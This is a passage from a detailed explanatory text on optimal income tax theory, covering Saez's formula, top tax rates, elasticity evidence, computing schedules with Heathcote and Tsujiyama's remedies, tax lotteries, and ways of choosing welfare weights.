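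Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and suggested that new rules should take effect only after two years. Publishing the program's code would make violations easier to see, because taxpayers could run it and check their bills. This is most useful for complicated rules, since savers would notice a 60% tax on their capital anyway. A delay helps less with long-lived investments. If a factory earns the same profit every year for 20 years, two years' notice protects only a tenth of the total profit. Whoever controls the program can also delete the delay if it is only a line of code.

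A government could put the rule on a blockchain that no single person can alter, but it could still pass a new tax on the same capital and collect it with another program. A rule that no one could change would prevent the government from correcting mistakes or raising money in a war. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences similarly notes that in monetary policy, a simple fixed rule can do worse than discretion because policymakers cannot respond to unexpected events.

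Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government should hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A similar compromise for taxes would be a program that counts a broken promise as a harm in itself. In the capital example, any penalty above £4 million for breaking the promise would keep the rate at 20%. This works only if the government can't easily replace the program when it wants the money.

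Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey argued in 1983 that a government could choose when its debts fall due so that later governments would want to stick to its tax plan. Debortoli, Nunes and Yared found in *Optimal Fiscal Policy without Commitment* that this does not generally work, even in Lucas and Stokey's model.

Reputation may protect savers better than code does. If the government in the example breaks its promise, it gains £4 million once. If nobody believes it the next time, it loses £60 million, so it should keep its word as long as it gives the next round at least a fifteenth of the weight it gives this one. This incentive is weaker for a government that expects to lose the next election or needs the money much more now because of an emergency.

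## 1998 to 2014: Saez's formula and how to compute a schedule from it

Diamond's 1998 formula depends on people's ability, which tax offices cannot observe. In *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, Saez (2001) rewrote it in terms of incomes and elasticities, which economists can estimate from tax records. Saez complained that discussions of tax reform had often ignored the theory and focused on deadweight loss, which leaves out fairness.

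Saez's method checks whether a small change to a tax schedule would raise welfare. If the schedule is the best possible, no small change can. The answer depends on a few measurable quantities, such as elasticities, which economists call sufficient statistics. It doesn't require a full model of the economy. Thomas Piketty had used the same method in 1997 for a Rawlsian planner.

### Raising the rate in one band

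Suppose a country has a million taxpayers, and the marginal rate on incomes around £50,000 is 40%. The planner raises it to 41% between £50,000 and £51,000 and changes nothing else. Of the taxpayers, 200,000 earn more than £51,000 and 8,000 earn within the band.

Everyone above the band pays £10 more, which brings in £2 million. Their marginal rate doesn't change, so if there are no income effects they earn the same as before. People within the band also pay up to £10 more, but this matters less the narrower the band is. If the people above have an average welfare weight of 0.4, the planner counts their payments as a loss of £0.8 million.

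People within the band now keep 59p of an extra pound instead of 60p, a drop of 1.7%. With an elasticity of 0.25, each of them earns about £208 less, and the government loses 40% of that, or £83. For 8,000 people this comes to £0.67 million. The taxpayers lose almost nothing by earning less, because the last pound they earned was barely worth the effort.

The reform therefore gains £2 million and loses £0.8 million and £0.67 million, so a rate of 40% is too low. To find the best rate, let H(z) again be the share of people who earn less than z, h(z) the density of incomes at z, and ḡ(z) the average welfare weight of those who earn more. If the planner raises the marginal rate by dτ in a band of width dz, the three effects per taxpayer are:

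- extra revenue of (1 − H(z)) dz dτ,
- a welfare loss of ḡ(z) (1 − H(z)) dz dτ,
- lost revenue of e × z h(z) × T′/(1 − T′) dz dτ.

Setting the sum to zero gives

T′(z) = (1 − ḡ(z)) / (1 − ḡ(z) + α(z) × e), where α(z) = z h(z)/(1 − H(z)).

In the example, z h(z) is £50,000 times 8 people per pound of income, or 400,000. Dividing this by the 200,000 people who earn more gives an α of 2. The best rate is then 0.6/(0.6 + 2 × 0.25), or about 55%.

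When someone on a curved schedule earns less, her marginal rate also changes, which alters her response. For h(z), the exact formula therefore uses the density that would arise if the schedule were linear around z.

Saez's formula is Diamond's in another form. Someone with 1% more ability earns about (1 + e)% more, so writing the formula in terms of incomes instead of ability turns Diamond's factor of 1 + 1/e into 1/e. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and α again equal to 2, both formulas give 37.5%. Halving the elasticity raises the rate to 50% in Diamond's formula but to 55% in Saez's, because the earlier calculation kept the distribution of ability fixed and this one keeps the distribution of incomes fixed. Saez's version suits a planner who has data on incomes and is unsure about the elasticity.

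The derivation also doesn't need Mirrlees's assumption that everyone has the same tastes. The formula uses only the average elasticity and the average weights. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give people who earn little by choice.

In American data, α rises with income at first, then falls, and is nearly constant at the top. Piketty and Saez summarise simulations that Saez ran with actual American incomes. The best marginal rates followed a U shape. They were high at the bottom, fell through the low incomes as α rose, and then climbed towards a constant rate at the top.

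### The rate at the top

Most political arguments about progressive taxes are about the top bracket, where the formula is simplest. Suppose a single rate τ applies to all income above z*, and the people who pay it earn z̄ on average. If the planner raises τ slightly, each of them pays more tax in proportion to z̄ − z*, the part of their income in the bracket. But each also earns less in proportion to e × z̄, since the whole income responds. Balancing the two, with g for the welfare weight at the top, gives

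τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a × e), where a = z̄/(z̄ − z*).

The Pareto parameter a measures how thin the top tail is. If people above a high threshold earn twice the threshold on average, a is 2. If they earn three times the threshold, the tail is thicker and a is 1.5. A thicker tail justifies a higher rate because more of the income lies above the threshold, where the extra tax applies.

In American tax returns for 1992 and 1993, Saez found that *a* was about 2 for wages at every threshold from $150,000 to nearly the highest in the data. Even people who earned more than $30 million earned about $60 million on average, so Sadka and Seade's zero rate for the very highest earner doesn't apply to real top brackets.

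| Elasticity | a = 1.5, g = 0 | a = 2, g = 0 | a = 1.5, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 67% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 25% |

With g = 0, the planner places no value on extra money for top earners, and the formula gives the rate that collects the most revenue from them. The rates include every tax on the last pound earned. An income tax of 50%, followed by VAT of 20% when the rest is spent, takes 58% in total, which is above the 57% in the table.

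Income effects raise the best rate, because people work more when a tax makes them poorer. Saez's fuller formula replaces a × e with the uncompensated elasticity eᵤ plus (a − 1) times the compensated elasticity. Suppose a is 2, g is 0 and the compensated elasticity is 0.5. Without income effects, the best rate is 50%. If income effects lower the uncompensated elasticity to 0.2, the best rate is 59%, even though the usual measure of deadweight loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the compensated elasticity.

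Some top earners might leave the country instead of working less. With g = 0, this adds a migration elasticity m to the formula's denominator, which becomes 1 + a × e + m. If a is 2 and e is 0.25, a migration elasticity of 0.5 cuts the best rate from 67% to 50%. Piketty and Saez think the true figure is probably below 0.25 for most countries. Among professional footballers in Europe, the elasticity is about 1 for foreigners but only about 0.15 for those playing in their home country, and most top earners are not foreigners. The elasticity is larger for a town than for a country, and it would be zero if all governments set the rate together.

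### How strongly do incomes respond?

The elasticity is the hardest number in the table to estimate. Gruber and Saez estimated in 2000 that it was 0.57 for Americans with incomes above $100,000 and less than a third of that for everyone else. In 2012, Piketty and Saez reported many estimates below 0.25. Some reforms had produced much larger responses, but tax avoidance was the cause in every case.

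The United States' 1986 reform cut the top rate from 50% to 28%. Reported top incomes surged, but high earners did not work longer hours. Part of the surge was business income that owners moved from corporate to personal tax returns. Executives also cashed in large numbers of stock options in 1992, just before the top rate rose. Denmark's tax system offers few opportunities to shift or retime income, and reported incomes there responded modestly to large reforms. The elasticity of reported income therefore depends partly on how well a government writes and enforces its tax laws.

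Avoidance can also mislead a planner about which kind of income to tax. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.2 for labour income and 0.5 for capital income. If nobody could relabel one as the other, the revenue-maximising flat rates would be 83% on labour and 67% on capital. If relabelling were free, the two rates would have to be equal, and with three quarters of income coming from labour, the best common rate would be 78%. If a planner then cut only the tax on capital, reported capital income would jump. The planner might conclude that capital income is very elastic and cut the rate further, even though much of the increase was relabelled wages.

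Most of these studies look at incomes one to five years after a reform, which may be too soon. Someone who works harder this year may get the reward much later, through a promotion or a better job. In a 2025 study, Henrik Kleven and co-authors tested this using Danish records of people who changed jobs. They found an elasticity of about 0.2 in the short run and about 0.5 in the long run. If the same holds for top earners, a planner who relied on the short-run figure would set a top rate of 77%, but a rate of 57% would raise the most revenue in the long run.

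People probably change how much they work only a little in the first few years after a reform, and considerably more over a career. The evidence for the long-run response is newer and more limited, so the long-run figure of 0.5 is less certain than the small short-run estimates.

### Who else loses when a top earner earns less?

Even a precise elasticity would not be enough to determine the top rate, because the formula also assumes that when a top earner makes £100 less, the government loses some tax and nobody else is affected. Whether that is true depends on why she makes less. Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for higher earners* lists three possible responses to a higher tax: working less, moving income between wages and capital, and bargaining for different pay.

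Suppose an executive stops pressing for a £100 rise because she would keep so little of it. At a top rate of 57%, the government loses £57 of tax, but the company still has the £100, which benefits its shareholders or other staff. Discouraging this kind of bargaining is a gain for everyone else. Let e_b be the part of the elasticity that comes from bargaining. The rate that is best for everyone outside the top bracket is then

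τ = (1 + a × e_b)/(1 + a × e).

With a = 1.5 and a total elasticity of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from bargaining, the optimal top tax rate rises from 57% to 83%. Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva published this calculation in 2014.

Their evidence comes from 18 rich countries since 1960. Where governments cut top tax rates a lot, the share of income going to the top 1% usually rose, and no country had a large rise in that share without a large cut in top rates. Yet the countries that cut their rates did not grow noticeably faster, which they should have done if top earners had responded by producing more. The three also found that when top rates are low, chief executives' pay depends more on things they don't control, such as how well their whole industry is doing. Piketty and Saez admit that this evidence is not conclusive, because governments that cut top taxes may also have deregulated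 finance or weakened unions, and rich people who gain influence may use it to get taxes cut.

The bargaining formula can also support lower rates. If people at the top receive less than they contribute, others lose when top earners cut back, and e_b is negative. A value of −0.2 with the same total elasticity gives a top rate of 40%.

Charles Jones made a related argument about innovation in 2022. The founder of a successful company may get very rich and still earn only a small fraction of what the idea is worth to everyone else. If a high top rate slows the discovery of new ideas, it lowers incomes throughout the economy. In Jones's model, this effect makes the best top rate substantially lower than Saez's, and negative under extreme assumptions. The argument is weaker if the government can subsidise innovation directly, but it's hard to design a research subsidy that covers innovations like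 a new way of running a supermarket.

Alejandro Badel, Mark Huggett and Wenlan Luo reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with a model in which people who expect to face a high top rate invest less in their skills. They then earn less throughout their careers, including in years when they are below the top bracket, so the government loses revenue that the simple formula leaves out. The rate that raises the most revenue in this model is 49%, compared with the 73% that the simple formula gives with an elasticity of 0.25.

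These results imply top tax rates from below 50% to above 80%. Estimating how reported incomes respond to taxes can't narrow the range much, because £100 less on a tax return looks the same whether it reflects less bargaining or fewer inventions. To tell them apart, a planner would have to know how output responds, which is much harder to measure.

### Subsidies for taking a job

For low earners, the main choice is often whether to work at all. Saez showed in 2002 that this can reverse the advice on how to tax them.

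If people adjust how much they earn in small steps, as in Mirrlees's model, the best rate on the first pounds of earnings is (g₀ − 1)/(g₀ − 1 + e₀), where g₀ is the welfare weight of people who earn nothing and e₀ measures how many more people stop working when low earners keep less. In Piketty and Saez's example, g₀ = 3 and e₀ = 0.5, so the rate is 80%. The government pays a generous grant to people without earnings and withdraws it quickly as earnings rise. Some low earners stop working as a result, but the government loses little revenue because they would have earned little anyway.

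Now suppose each person can only take one particular job or stay out of work. The relevant rate is then the participation tax rate. If g₁ is the welfare weight of low-paid workers and e₁ is the elasticity of their number, the best rate is

τ₁ = (1 − g₁)/(1 − g₁ + e₁).

This rate is negative whenever g₁ is above 1, so the planner should give low-paid workers more than it gives people without jobs. With g₁ = 1.1 and e₁ = 0.5, the rate is −25%, so someone who takes a job paying £10,000 is £12,500 better off.

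To check this, suppose 1,000 people hold such jobs and the planner gives each of them another £100. This costs £100,000 and the planner values it at £110,000, a gain of £10,000. The reward for working rises by 0.8%, which draws four more people into work. Each of them costs the government £2,500 more than before, and the total of £10,000 cancels the gain.

In practice people choose both whether to work and how much. A subsidy for low-paid work also tempts people who earn slightly more to cut their hours. If the choice of whether to work responds more strongly, the best schedule has low or negative rates on the first earnings and high rates further up, where the subsidy runs out. The Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States has this shape, as did Family Credit in Britain. When Piketty and Saez wrote in 2012, American marginal rates were close to zero on the first $15,000 of earnings and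 much higher on the next $15,000. They point out that governments may have moved in this direction partly because voters came to think less of people who don't work, which in the formulas means a lower g₀.

The result also depends on why people are out of work. In 2024, 16.3% of Americans aged 25 to 54 reported no earnings. *Practical Optimal Income Taxation* (Heathcote and Tsujiyama, 2026) compares two explanations in a model of the American economy with a utilitarian planner. If 5% of people are unable to work, the planner should give everyone about $24,000 and withdraw it at rates that start at 100% and fall over a wide range of incomes. If instead 5% stay at home because going to work has a fixed cost, the rate on earnings up to about $21,000 should be only 16%. The rate still isn't negative, because people with jobs are better off on average than people without, so a small tax on working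 that pays for a larger grant to everyone raises welfare.

### Finding a schedule that satisfies the formula

A tax office can't find the best rates just by putting its current income data into Saez's formula. The data show what people earn under the present taxes, and they would earn different amounts under new ones. The welfare weights would also change, because redistribution makes the poor less poor, and the elasticities might change too. The formula holds at the best schedule only when the incomes, weights and elasticities in it are those that schedule would produce. It can therefore help recognise the best schedule, but finding that schedule takes further work.

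Suppose there are two groups of equal size, whose members would earn £10,000 and £40,000 without taxes. The planner sets a flat tax and shares the proceeds equally. The elasticity is 0.5, and utility is the logarithm of consumption minus the cost of effort. The formula for a flat tax is the top-rate formula with a = 1, where g is the average welfare weight, with each group counted in proportion to its income.

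| Tax rate now | Weight of poorer group | Weight of richer group | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 42% |
| 42% | 1.29 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 26% | 1.39 | 0.61 | 32% |
| 32% | 1.35 | 0.65 | 30% |

A planner who applied the formula once, starting from no taxes, would set the rate at 42%. At that rate the groups are much more equal, so the formula now gives 26%. Further rounds settle at about 30%, which is the best flat rate. Moving halfway to the new answer each time avoids the swings and gives 21%, 27%, 29% and then 30%.

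For a full schedule, a program repeats the same steps with many types of people:

1. Choose a utility function, a social welfare function and a revenue requirement. Divide the population into types by productivity, for example by working out which productivity would lead someone to choose the income on her tax return.
2. Guess a marginal tax rate for each type.
3. Calculate what each type would earn and consume at those rates, and adjust the payment that everyone receives until the budget balances.
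4. From the results, calculate the welfare weights, the elasticities and the share of people above each type.
5. Put these numbers into the formula to get a new marginal rate for each type.
6. If the new rates differ noticeably from the old ones, return to step 3 with the new rates or with an average of the two. Otherwise stop.

The third step needs a utility function and a distribution of productivity, which Saez's method had seemed to make unnecessary. Sufficient statistics can show whether a small change to the present taxes would help, but to predict incomes under a very different schedule, the program needs a full model like Mirrlees's.

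### Too few types

The iteration can also give badly wrong results if the program divides people into too few types. Heathcote and Tsujiyama tested it on their American model with between 10 and 10,000 types. They compared the results with the true optimum for the same types, which they found by solving Mirrlees's problem directly. The table gives the welfare gain over an approximation of the current American system, as a percentage of consumption. The last column is for schedules defined by five numbers.

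| Number of types | True optimum for these types | Iterating on the formula | Best five-number schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 4.40 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 6.66 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 20.13 | −2.88 | 1.87 |

With 10 types, the iteration produces a schedule worse than the current system. The true optimum for 10 types is also misleading, because its gain of 20% is almost ten times what is possible when productivity varies continuously.

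The exaggerated gain comes from missing incentive constraints. At the optimum, each type is usually only just unwilling to imitate the next one down. Removing every second type from the model leaves nobody with a close neighbour to imitate, so the planner can take more from the able. In the earlier two-type schedule, the jump from 27% to at least 82% just above the low type's income was harmless only because nobody wanted to earn an income in that range. With 10 types, the best schedule has the same kind of jump, to over 90%, after each type's income, but a real population would include people with incomes in those ranges.

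The iteration fails because it can't produce these jumps. It usually assumes that the marginal rate stays constant around each type's income, so the schedule it finds leaves abler people with more than they need to stop them imitating others. Most programs also use a formula that is only correct for continuous ability. Heathcote and Tsujiyama derived the right one for separate types. If each type is κ times as productive as the one below, Diamond's factor of 1 + 1/e becomes

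(1 − κ^−(1 + 1/e))/(κ − 1).

With 10 types, κ is 2.25, and for an elasticity of 0.5 the factor drops from 3 to 0.73. In the two-type example, where κ is 2 and the elasticity is 1, the corrected factor gives the low type the correct marginal rate of 27%, while the continuous formula gives 50%.

This problem has affected published results. Heathcote and Tsujiyama reran the simulation from Mankiw and colleagues' survey with about 14,300 types instead of 144, and the marginal rates for the lowest earners fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Anyone with a program of this kind can run the same check by increasing the number of types and seeing whether the rates change. The check also matters for research on AI planners, which often uses Saez's formula as a benchmark.

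Heathcote and Tsujiyama suggest three remedies. The simplest is to use at least 1,000 types, spaced evenly in the logarithm of productivity. Even spacing in pounds would put too few types among ordinary earners.

If that takes too long, a program can treat ability as continuous and solve differential equations, as Mirrlees did in 1971. One equation describes how utility U must rise with productivity n to keep people from imitating those just below them:

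U′(n) = l^(1 + 1/e)/n,

where l is the amount of work. Abler people can earn the same income with less effort, so the planner has to leave them better off by that much. The other equation describes how T′/(1 − T′) changes with n, and comes from differentiating the tax formula. The program then moves through the ability distribution in small steps. With 100 steps the schedule was indistinguishable from the accurate one. With 50 it was wrong at the bottom, and with 10 the method broke down. Large steps only make the arithmetic less accurate, whereas a small number of types changes the problem that the program is solving.

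The third remedy is to look for the best schedule within a simple family, rather than the best of any shape. Heathcote and Tsujiyama used schedules with a lump-sum payment and a marginal rate that is a polynomial in the logarithm of income. The simplest is a flat tax with an equal payment to everyone. Its best rate is 49%, which achieves a gain of 1.36%, about two thirds of the maximum. Letting the rate rise steadily with the logarithm of income increases the gain to 1.93%, and adding two more terms to the polynomial increases it to 2.01%. These schedules are too smooth to exploit gaps between types, so the program gets nearly the same answer with 10 types as with 10,000.

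For a government, this may be the best remedy even when computing power is plentiful. Legislators could debate a schedule described by five numbers, and switching to the most flexible schedule would gain only another 0.06% of consumption. Mirrlees's guess that a flat tax would do nearly as well looks too optimistic in this model, but most of the loss from a flat tax disappears once the marginal rate can rise with income.

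### When people differ in more than ability

Saez's formula still holds if people differ in tastes as well as productivity, as long as few would jump to a very different income after a small reform. Computing a schedule for such a population is much harder.

When people differ only in productivity, single crossing puts them in order, and a program needs to compare each type only with its neighbours. There is no longer a single order when people also differ in how much they dislike long hours, because a productive person who hates them may earn the same as a less productive person who doesn't mind them. Any type might then want to imitate any other, so the program has to check every pair. Five levels of productivity and five elasticities make 25 types and 600 incentive constraints.

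The constraints also make the search harder, because a scheme halfway between two that satisfy them all may violate one. A program that improves a scheme in small steps can therefore stop at one that is better than all nearby schemes but far from the best.

Kübler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization*, avoid this by replacing the constraints with penalties, one for each way a type could gain by imitating another and one for spending more than the economy produces. With the penalties fixed, their program can find the best income and consumption for each type separately, which turns one large problem into 25 small ones. It then raises the penalties on constraints that the result breaks, lowers them on constraints that the result more than satisfies, and repeats the process. In one version of the 25-type problem, two million rounds took about three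 minutes.

The program often keeps switching between several schemes instead of settling on one. Kübler and colleagues proved that the share of rounds in which each scheme appears, with rounds weighted by step size, approaches that scheme's probability in the best lottery over tax schedules. In such a lottery, people choose a contract first, and a random draw then decides how much they must earn and how much tax they pay.

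A lottery can raise welfare because it deters imitation. If the planner wants to stop people who find long hours very unpleasant from claiming a contract meant for more flexible people, it can add to that contract a tiny chance of having to work extremely long hours. The risk frightens the first group much more than the second, and the extreme hours are rarely required.

In the 25-type example, hidden information causes a loss equivalent to 7.16% of consumption under the best ordinary schedule. Lotteries reduce the loss to 5.21% if there is no limit on how much the planner can make people work. With a cap slightly above the most anyone works under the ordinary schedule, the loss is 6.91%, so almost all the benefit depends on threatening a few people with impossible hours. Lotteries would also make identical people pay different taxes by chance, which conflicts with horizontal equity even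 more plainly than a tax on height does.

A planner who rejects lotteries can still use the result as an upper bound, because no ordinary schedule can do better than the best lottery. Under the realistic cap, the ordinary schedule therefore falls short of the best the planner could achieve by at most 0.25% of consumption. Finding the best ordinary schedule remains difficult, and Kübler and colleagues took theirs from earlier work by Kenneth Judd and co-authors.

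The example has only five levels of productivity, and the second is twice the first. Heathcote and Tsujiyama's results suggest that such a coarse division makes both kinds of schedule look better than they would be in a real population. A version with 1,000 levels of productivity and five elasticities would have 5,000 types and about 25 million incentive constraints.

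## From 2016: How to choose the welfare weights

Saez's formulas take the welfare weights as given, but the weights can change the answer as much as any estimate can. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, the best top rate is 57% if the planner places no value on extra money for top earners (g = 0). It falls to 47% if a pound in their hands is worth a third as much as a pound of public revenue, and to zero if it is worth just as much (g = 1).

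Economists usually derive the weights from a utility function. Hammitt (2026), writing about cost-benefit analysis, points out that nobody has an objective method for comparing well-being between people. Each way of estimating how the value of money falls with income relies on strong assumptions, so he concludes that analysts must use judgment to choose the weights. Charles Manski worries that his fellow economists often assume welfare functions far from what people want, and sometimes choose one because it justifies a policy they already favour.

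### Weights for desert, opportunity and poverty

A utilitarian planner would equalise all incomes if taxes didn't affect how much people worked. Martin Feldstein and Gregory Mankiw used this as an argument against utilitarianism, since many people would still think it unfair to take everything someone earns. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, responded by separating the weights from utility. Society assigns each person a weight directly. It can depend on her consumption, her income, the tax she pays, and traits such as family background, even if the tax office can't observe them. The planner averages the weights at each income and puts them into Saez's formula, which otherwise stays the same. A small reform that leaves revenue unchanged is an improvement if

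Σ gᵢ ΔTᵢ < 0,

where ΔTᵢ is the change in person i's tax.

The weights can then reflect what people would have done under other taxes. Suppose 80 people out of 100 work for the same wage, and a flat tax pays for an equal grant to everyone. The planner values a pound given to someone without a job twice as much as a pound given to a worker, and the elasticity is 0.25. The best tax rate is 40%. Now suppose that five of the 20 people without jobs would work if there were no grant, and that the planner thinks they deserve no help and gives them a weight of zero. The best rate falls to 27%.

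Equality of opportunity leads to different weights. In John Roemer's version, society should compensate people for a disadvantaged background but not for differences in effort. Saez and Stantcheva gave a weight of 1 to Americans whose parents' incomes were in the bottom half and 0 to everyone else. The people with a weight of 1 are half of the population but only 17% of the top 1% by income, so the average weight in that top group is about a third of the overall average. The table compares the results with those of a utilitarian planner who uses logarithmic utility, for an elasticity of 0.5.

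| Income percentile | Average weight above it, equal opportunity | Best marginal rate | Average weight above it, utilitarian | Best marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.89 | 53% | 0.79 | 67% |
| 50th | 0.75 | 45% | 0.57 | 58% |
| 75th | 0.61 | 40% | 0.39 | 51% |
| 90th | 0.47 | 34% | 0.26 | 42% |
| 99th | 0.34 | 46% | 0.08 | 54% |
| 99.9th | 0.33 | 47% | 0.02 | 56% |

The equal-opportunity rates are lower throughout, because a fair number of high earners had poor parents. But these weights are crude, since a homeless man whose parents were rich gets a weight of zero.

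Governments also say they want to reduce poverty. Ravi Kanbur, Michael Keen and Matti Tuomala showed in 1994 that a planner who only minimises the total shortfall of incomes below a poverty line should subsidise the poorest workers' earnings at the margin. The subsidy gets them to work more, but the planner ignores how unpleasant the extra work is, so the policy can leave everyone worse off. Saez and Stantcheva instead gave all the weight to people below the line and measured gains and losses as those people value them. The best marginal tax rates at the bottom then become positive and usually high. Saez and Stantcheva could also rule out most taxes on height by giving weight only to whichever group the tax discriminates against.

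### Improvements that lead back to the start

Saez and Stantcheva's planner can judge small reforms but has no overall objective. Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that many of the welfare weights such a planner could use rank tax policies inconsistently.

Sher's example has three regions with different taxes. We can imagine one worker in each, with Eve in the East, Ian in the interior and Wes in the West. Without taxes, each would earn £1,000, and £500 would just compensate them for the effort. The planner has libertarian weights, so it values another pound more for people who pay more tax.

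| | Eve | Ian | Wes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | Pays a fixed £500 | Faces a 100% rate, so earns and pays nothing | Pays a fixed £250 |
| Schedule B | Faces a 100% rate, so earns and pays nothing | Pays a fixed £500 | Pays a fixed £250 |

Both schedules raise £750. Eve and Ian are equally well off under either, because a £500 bill and £500 of effort use up everything they earn. Starting from schedule B, the planner makes four reforms:

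1. It moves £1 of tax from Wes to Eve. Wes has been paying more than Eve, so the planner counts this as an improvement.
2. It gradually swaps Eve's and Ian's taxes, adjusting their marginal rates and fixed charges together so that neither ever gains or loses. Revenue stays the same, so the planner is indifferent.
3. Eve now pays £501 and Wes £249. The planner moves the £1 back to Wes, which also counts as an improvement.
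4. It swaps Eve's and Ian's taxes back, and is again indifferent.

The planner has made two improvements and is back at schedule B.

Sher proved that such loops also exist when taxes depend only on income, and that they can be arbitrarily small. The proof assumes no income effects. The only weights that avoid loops depend only on a person's fixed traits and level of well-being. The equal-opportunity weights pass this test, because taxes can't change who someone's parents were. Weights based on taxes paid fail it. So do weights based on consumption alone, like those for poverty, because two people can consume the same amount while one works much harder for it.

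With libertarian weights, a program that improves taxes through a series of small reforms could cycle through the same schedules while recording steady progress. Requiring a gain at every step would not prevent this, because the program could add small transfers to the swaps so that each step counted as an improvement. The program might also stop at a schedule that no small reform improves. But another program with the same weights could stop at a different schedule, and Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method can't determine which is better.

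Sher's remedy is to put the moral concern into the objective. A planner with libertarian sympathies could maximise total utility minus a moral penalty for the tax each person pays. This objective ranks all schedules consistently, but the planner might reject a schedule that would make everyone better off. Sher accepts this as part of taking rights seriously, although many economists would not.

### What people deserve and what they can help

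Mankiw proposed in 2010 that people deserve an income equal to what they contribute to society. On this view, taxes should pay for public services and correct harms like pollution, but the planner shouldn't take money from one person just because another would benefit more from it. The argument depends on pay matching contribution. Some executives may earn more than they contribute because they bargain well, while some inventors earn far less than their ideas are worth. Even pay that matches contribution partly rewards talent, which people are born with.

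Weinzierl's principle of equal sacrifice goes back to John Stuart Mill. If incomes are fixed, the tax should satisfy

u(z) − u(z − T) = the same amount for everyone.

With logarithmic utility, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same share of their income. If utility flattens out faster, the tax is progressive. With u = −1/c, for example, if someone earning £20,000 pays 10%, someone earning £100,000 pays 36%. But nobody receives a transfer, because everybody has to give something up. Equal sacrifice can therefore justify high rates on the rich, but to justify a grant to people who are unable to work, the planner has to combine it with another principle, as Weinzierl did.

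Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet distinguish between what people can and can't help. They argue that the planner should redistribute between two people with the same tastes if one can earn more per hour, but not between two people who can earn the same if one just prefers to work less. *Fair Income Tax* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) turns principles like these into a simple test for comparing tax schedules, based on the highest average tax rate that people on low incomes face.

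The two principles conflict when the planner sees only incomes, because it can't tell a hard-working person with a low wage from a highly skilled one who prefers leisure. Saez and Stantcheva describe one of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's compromises. It puts all the weight on people with the lowest wage and, among them, on those who get the least from the government. Suppose the lowest wage is £10 an hour, so full-time work at that wage pays £400 a week. Under this compromise, everyone who earns up to £400 should get the same grant and face a marginal tax rate of zero. Above that, rates should raise as much revenue as possible, which means 67% where α is 2 and the elasticity is 0.25. This is almost the reverse of the utilitarian advice to withdraw a large grant quickly from low earners.

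The survey *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2018) keeps a social welfare function and uses fairness principles to decide how to measure each person's utility. This avoids Sher's loops. Someone still has to decide which differences people are responsible for. For example, a dislike of long hours might be a taste or a symptom of illness.

### Inferring weights from existing taxes

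Instead of arguing about principles, an economist can ask which weights would make the present taxes optimal. This is the inverse-optimum method. For the top bracket, rearranging Saez's formula gives

g = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ).

If the top rate is 50% and a is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.25 implies a weight of 0.63 on top earners. An elasticity of 0.5 implies 0.25, and an elasticity of 1 implies −0.5, as if the government would give up revenue to make them poorer. An economist can therefore infer very different values from the same tax law, depending on how strongly they think people respond. The legislators who wrote the law may have assumed a different elasticity.

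Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, applied the method to American income tax returns and found that a dollar for the poor gets about 1.5 to 2 times the weight of a dollar for the rich. Hendren interprets these weights as prices rather than moral judgments, because the government could turn $1 for the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. If the figure is $1.50, a housing programme that gives the poor $1 at a cost of $1.40 to the rich is a cheaper way to help the poor than the tax system is. The weights are useful for judging the programme, but they don't show whether the tax system should redistribute more.

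The method is circular as a source of moral weights, because it assumes that the present taxes are right. A program that used the results would recommend the taxes the country already has. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, tried to avoid this by using parties' detailed election proposals instead of current law. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. But all the parties' weights were very close to those implied by the existing system. The parties probably start from the current taxes and propose changes that they think they can get through parliament, since it seems unlikely that rivals agree so closely about fairness.

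### Asking people

Surveys can inform the welfare weights without depending on current law. Saez and Stantcheva asked about 1,100 Americans online which of two families most deserved a $1,000 tax break. In one comparison, both families had $35,000 left after tax, but one had earned $50,000 and the other $40,000. A utilitarian would call them equally deserving. Only 37% of respondents did, while 55% chose the family that had earned more and paid more tax. In another comparison, both families paid $10,000 in tax, so a libertarian should consider them equally deserving, but 56% of respondents chose the family with the lower income.

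Other answers were even further from utilitarianism. Respondents compared a woman who loves expensive restaurants and always feels short of money with a frugal woman on the same income. A utilitarian would favour the first, because she gets more out of each dollar, but only 4% agreed. About 22% chose the frugal woman, and the rest thought it made no difference.

Saez and Stantcheva turned such choices into weights by assuming that a family's weight falls with its income after tax and rises with α times the tax it pays. If taxes did not affect behaviour, the best marginal tax rate would then be 1/(1 + α) at every income.

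| Answers used | Estimated α | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 73% |
| Only comparisons of families with incomes below $500,000 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Liberal respondents | 0.17 | 85% |
| Conservative respondents | 0.77 | 57% |

Dropping the richest imaginary families from the questions lowers the rate by 12 percentage points, although people's values haven't changed. This sensitivity to the questions is the main weakness of survey weights. The weights in the table also depend on taxes paid, so they can rank tax policies in a loop. Sher points out that if a respondent ranks tax policies consistently, such weights must misrepresent her views on at least some of them.

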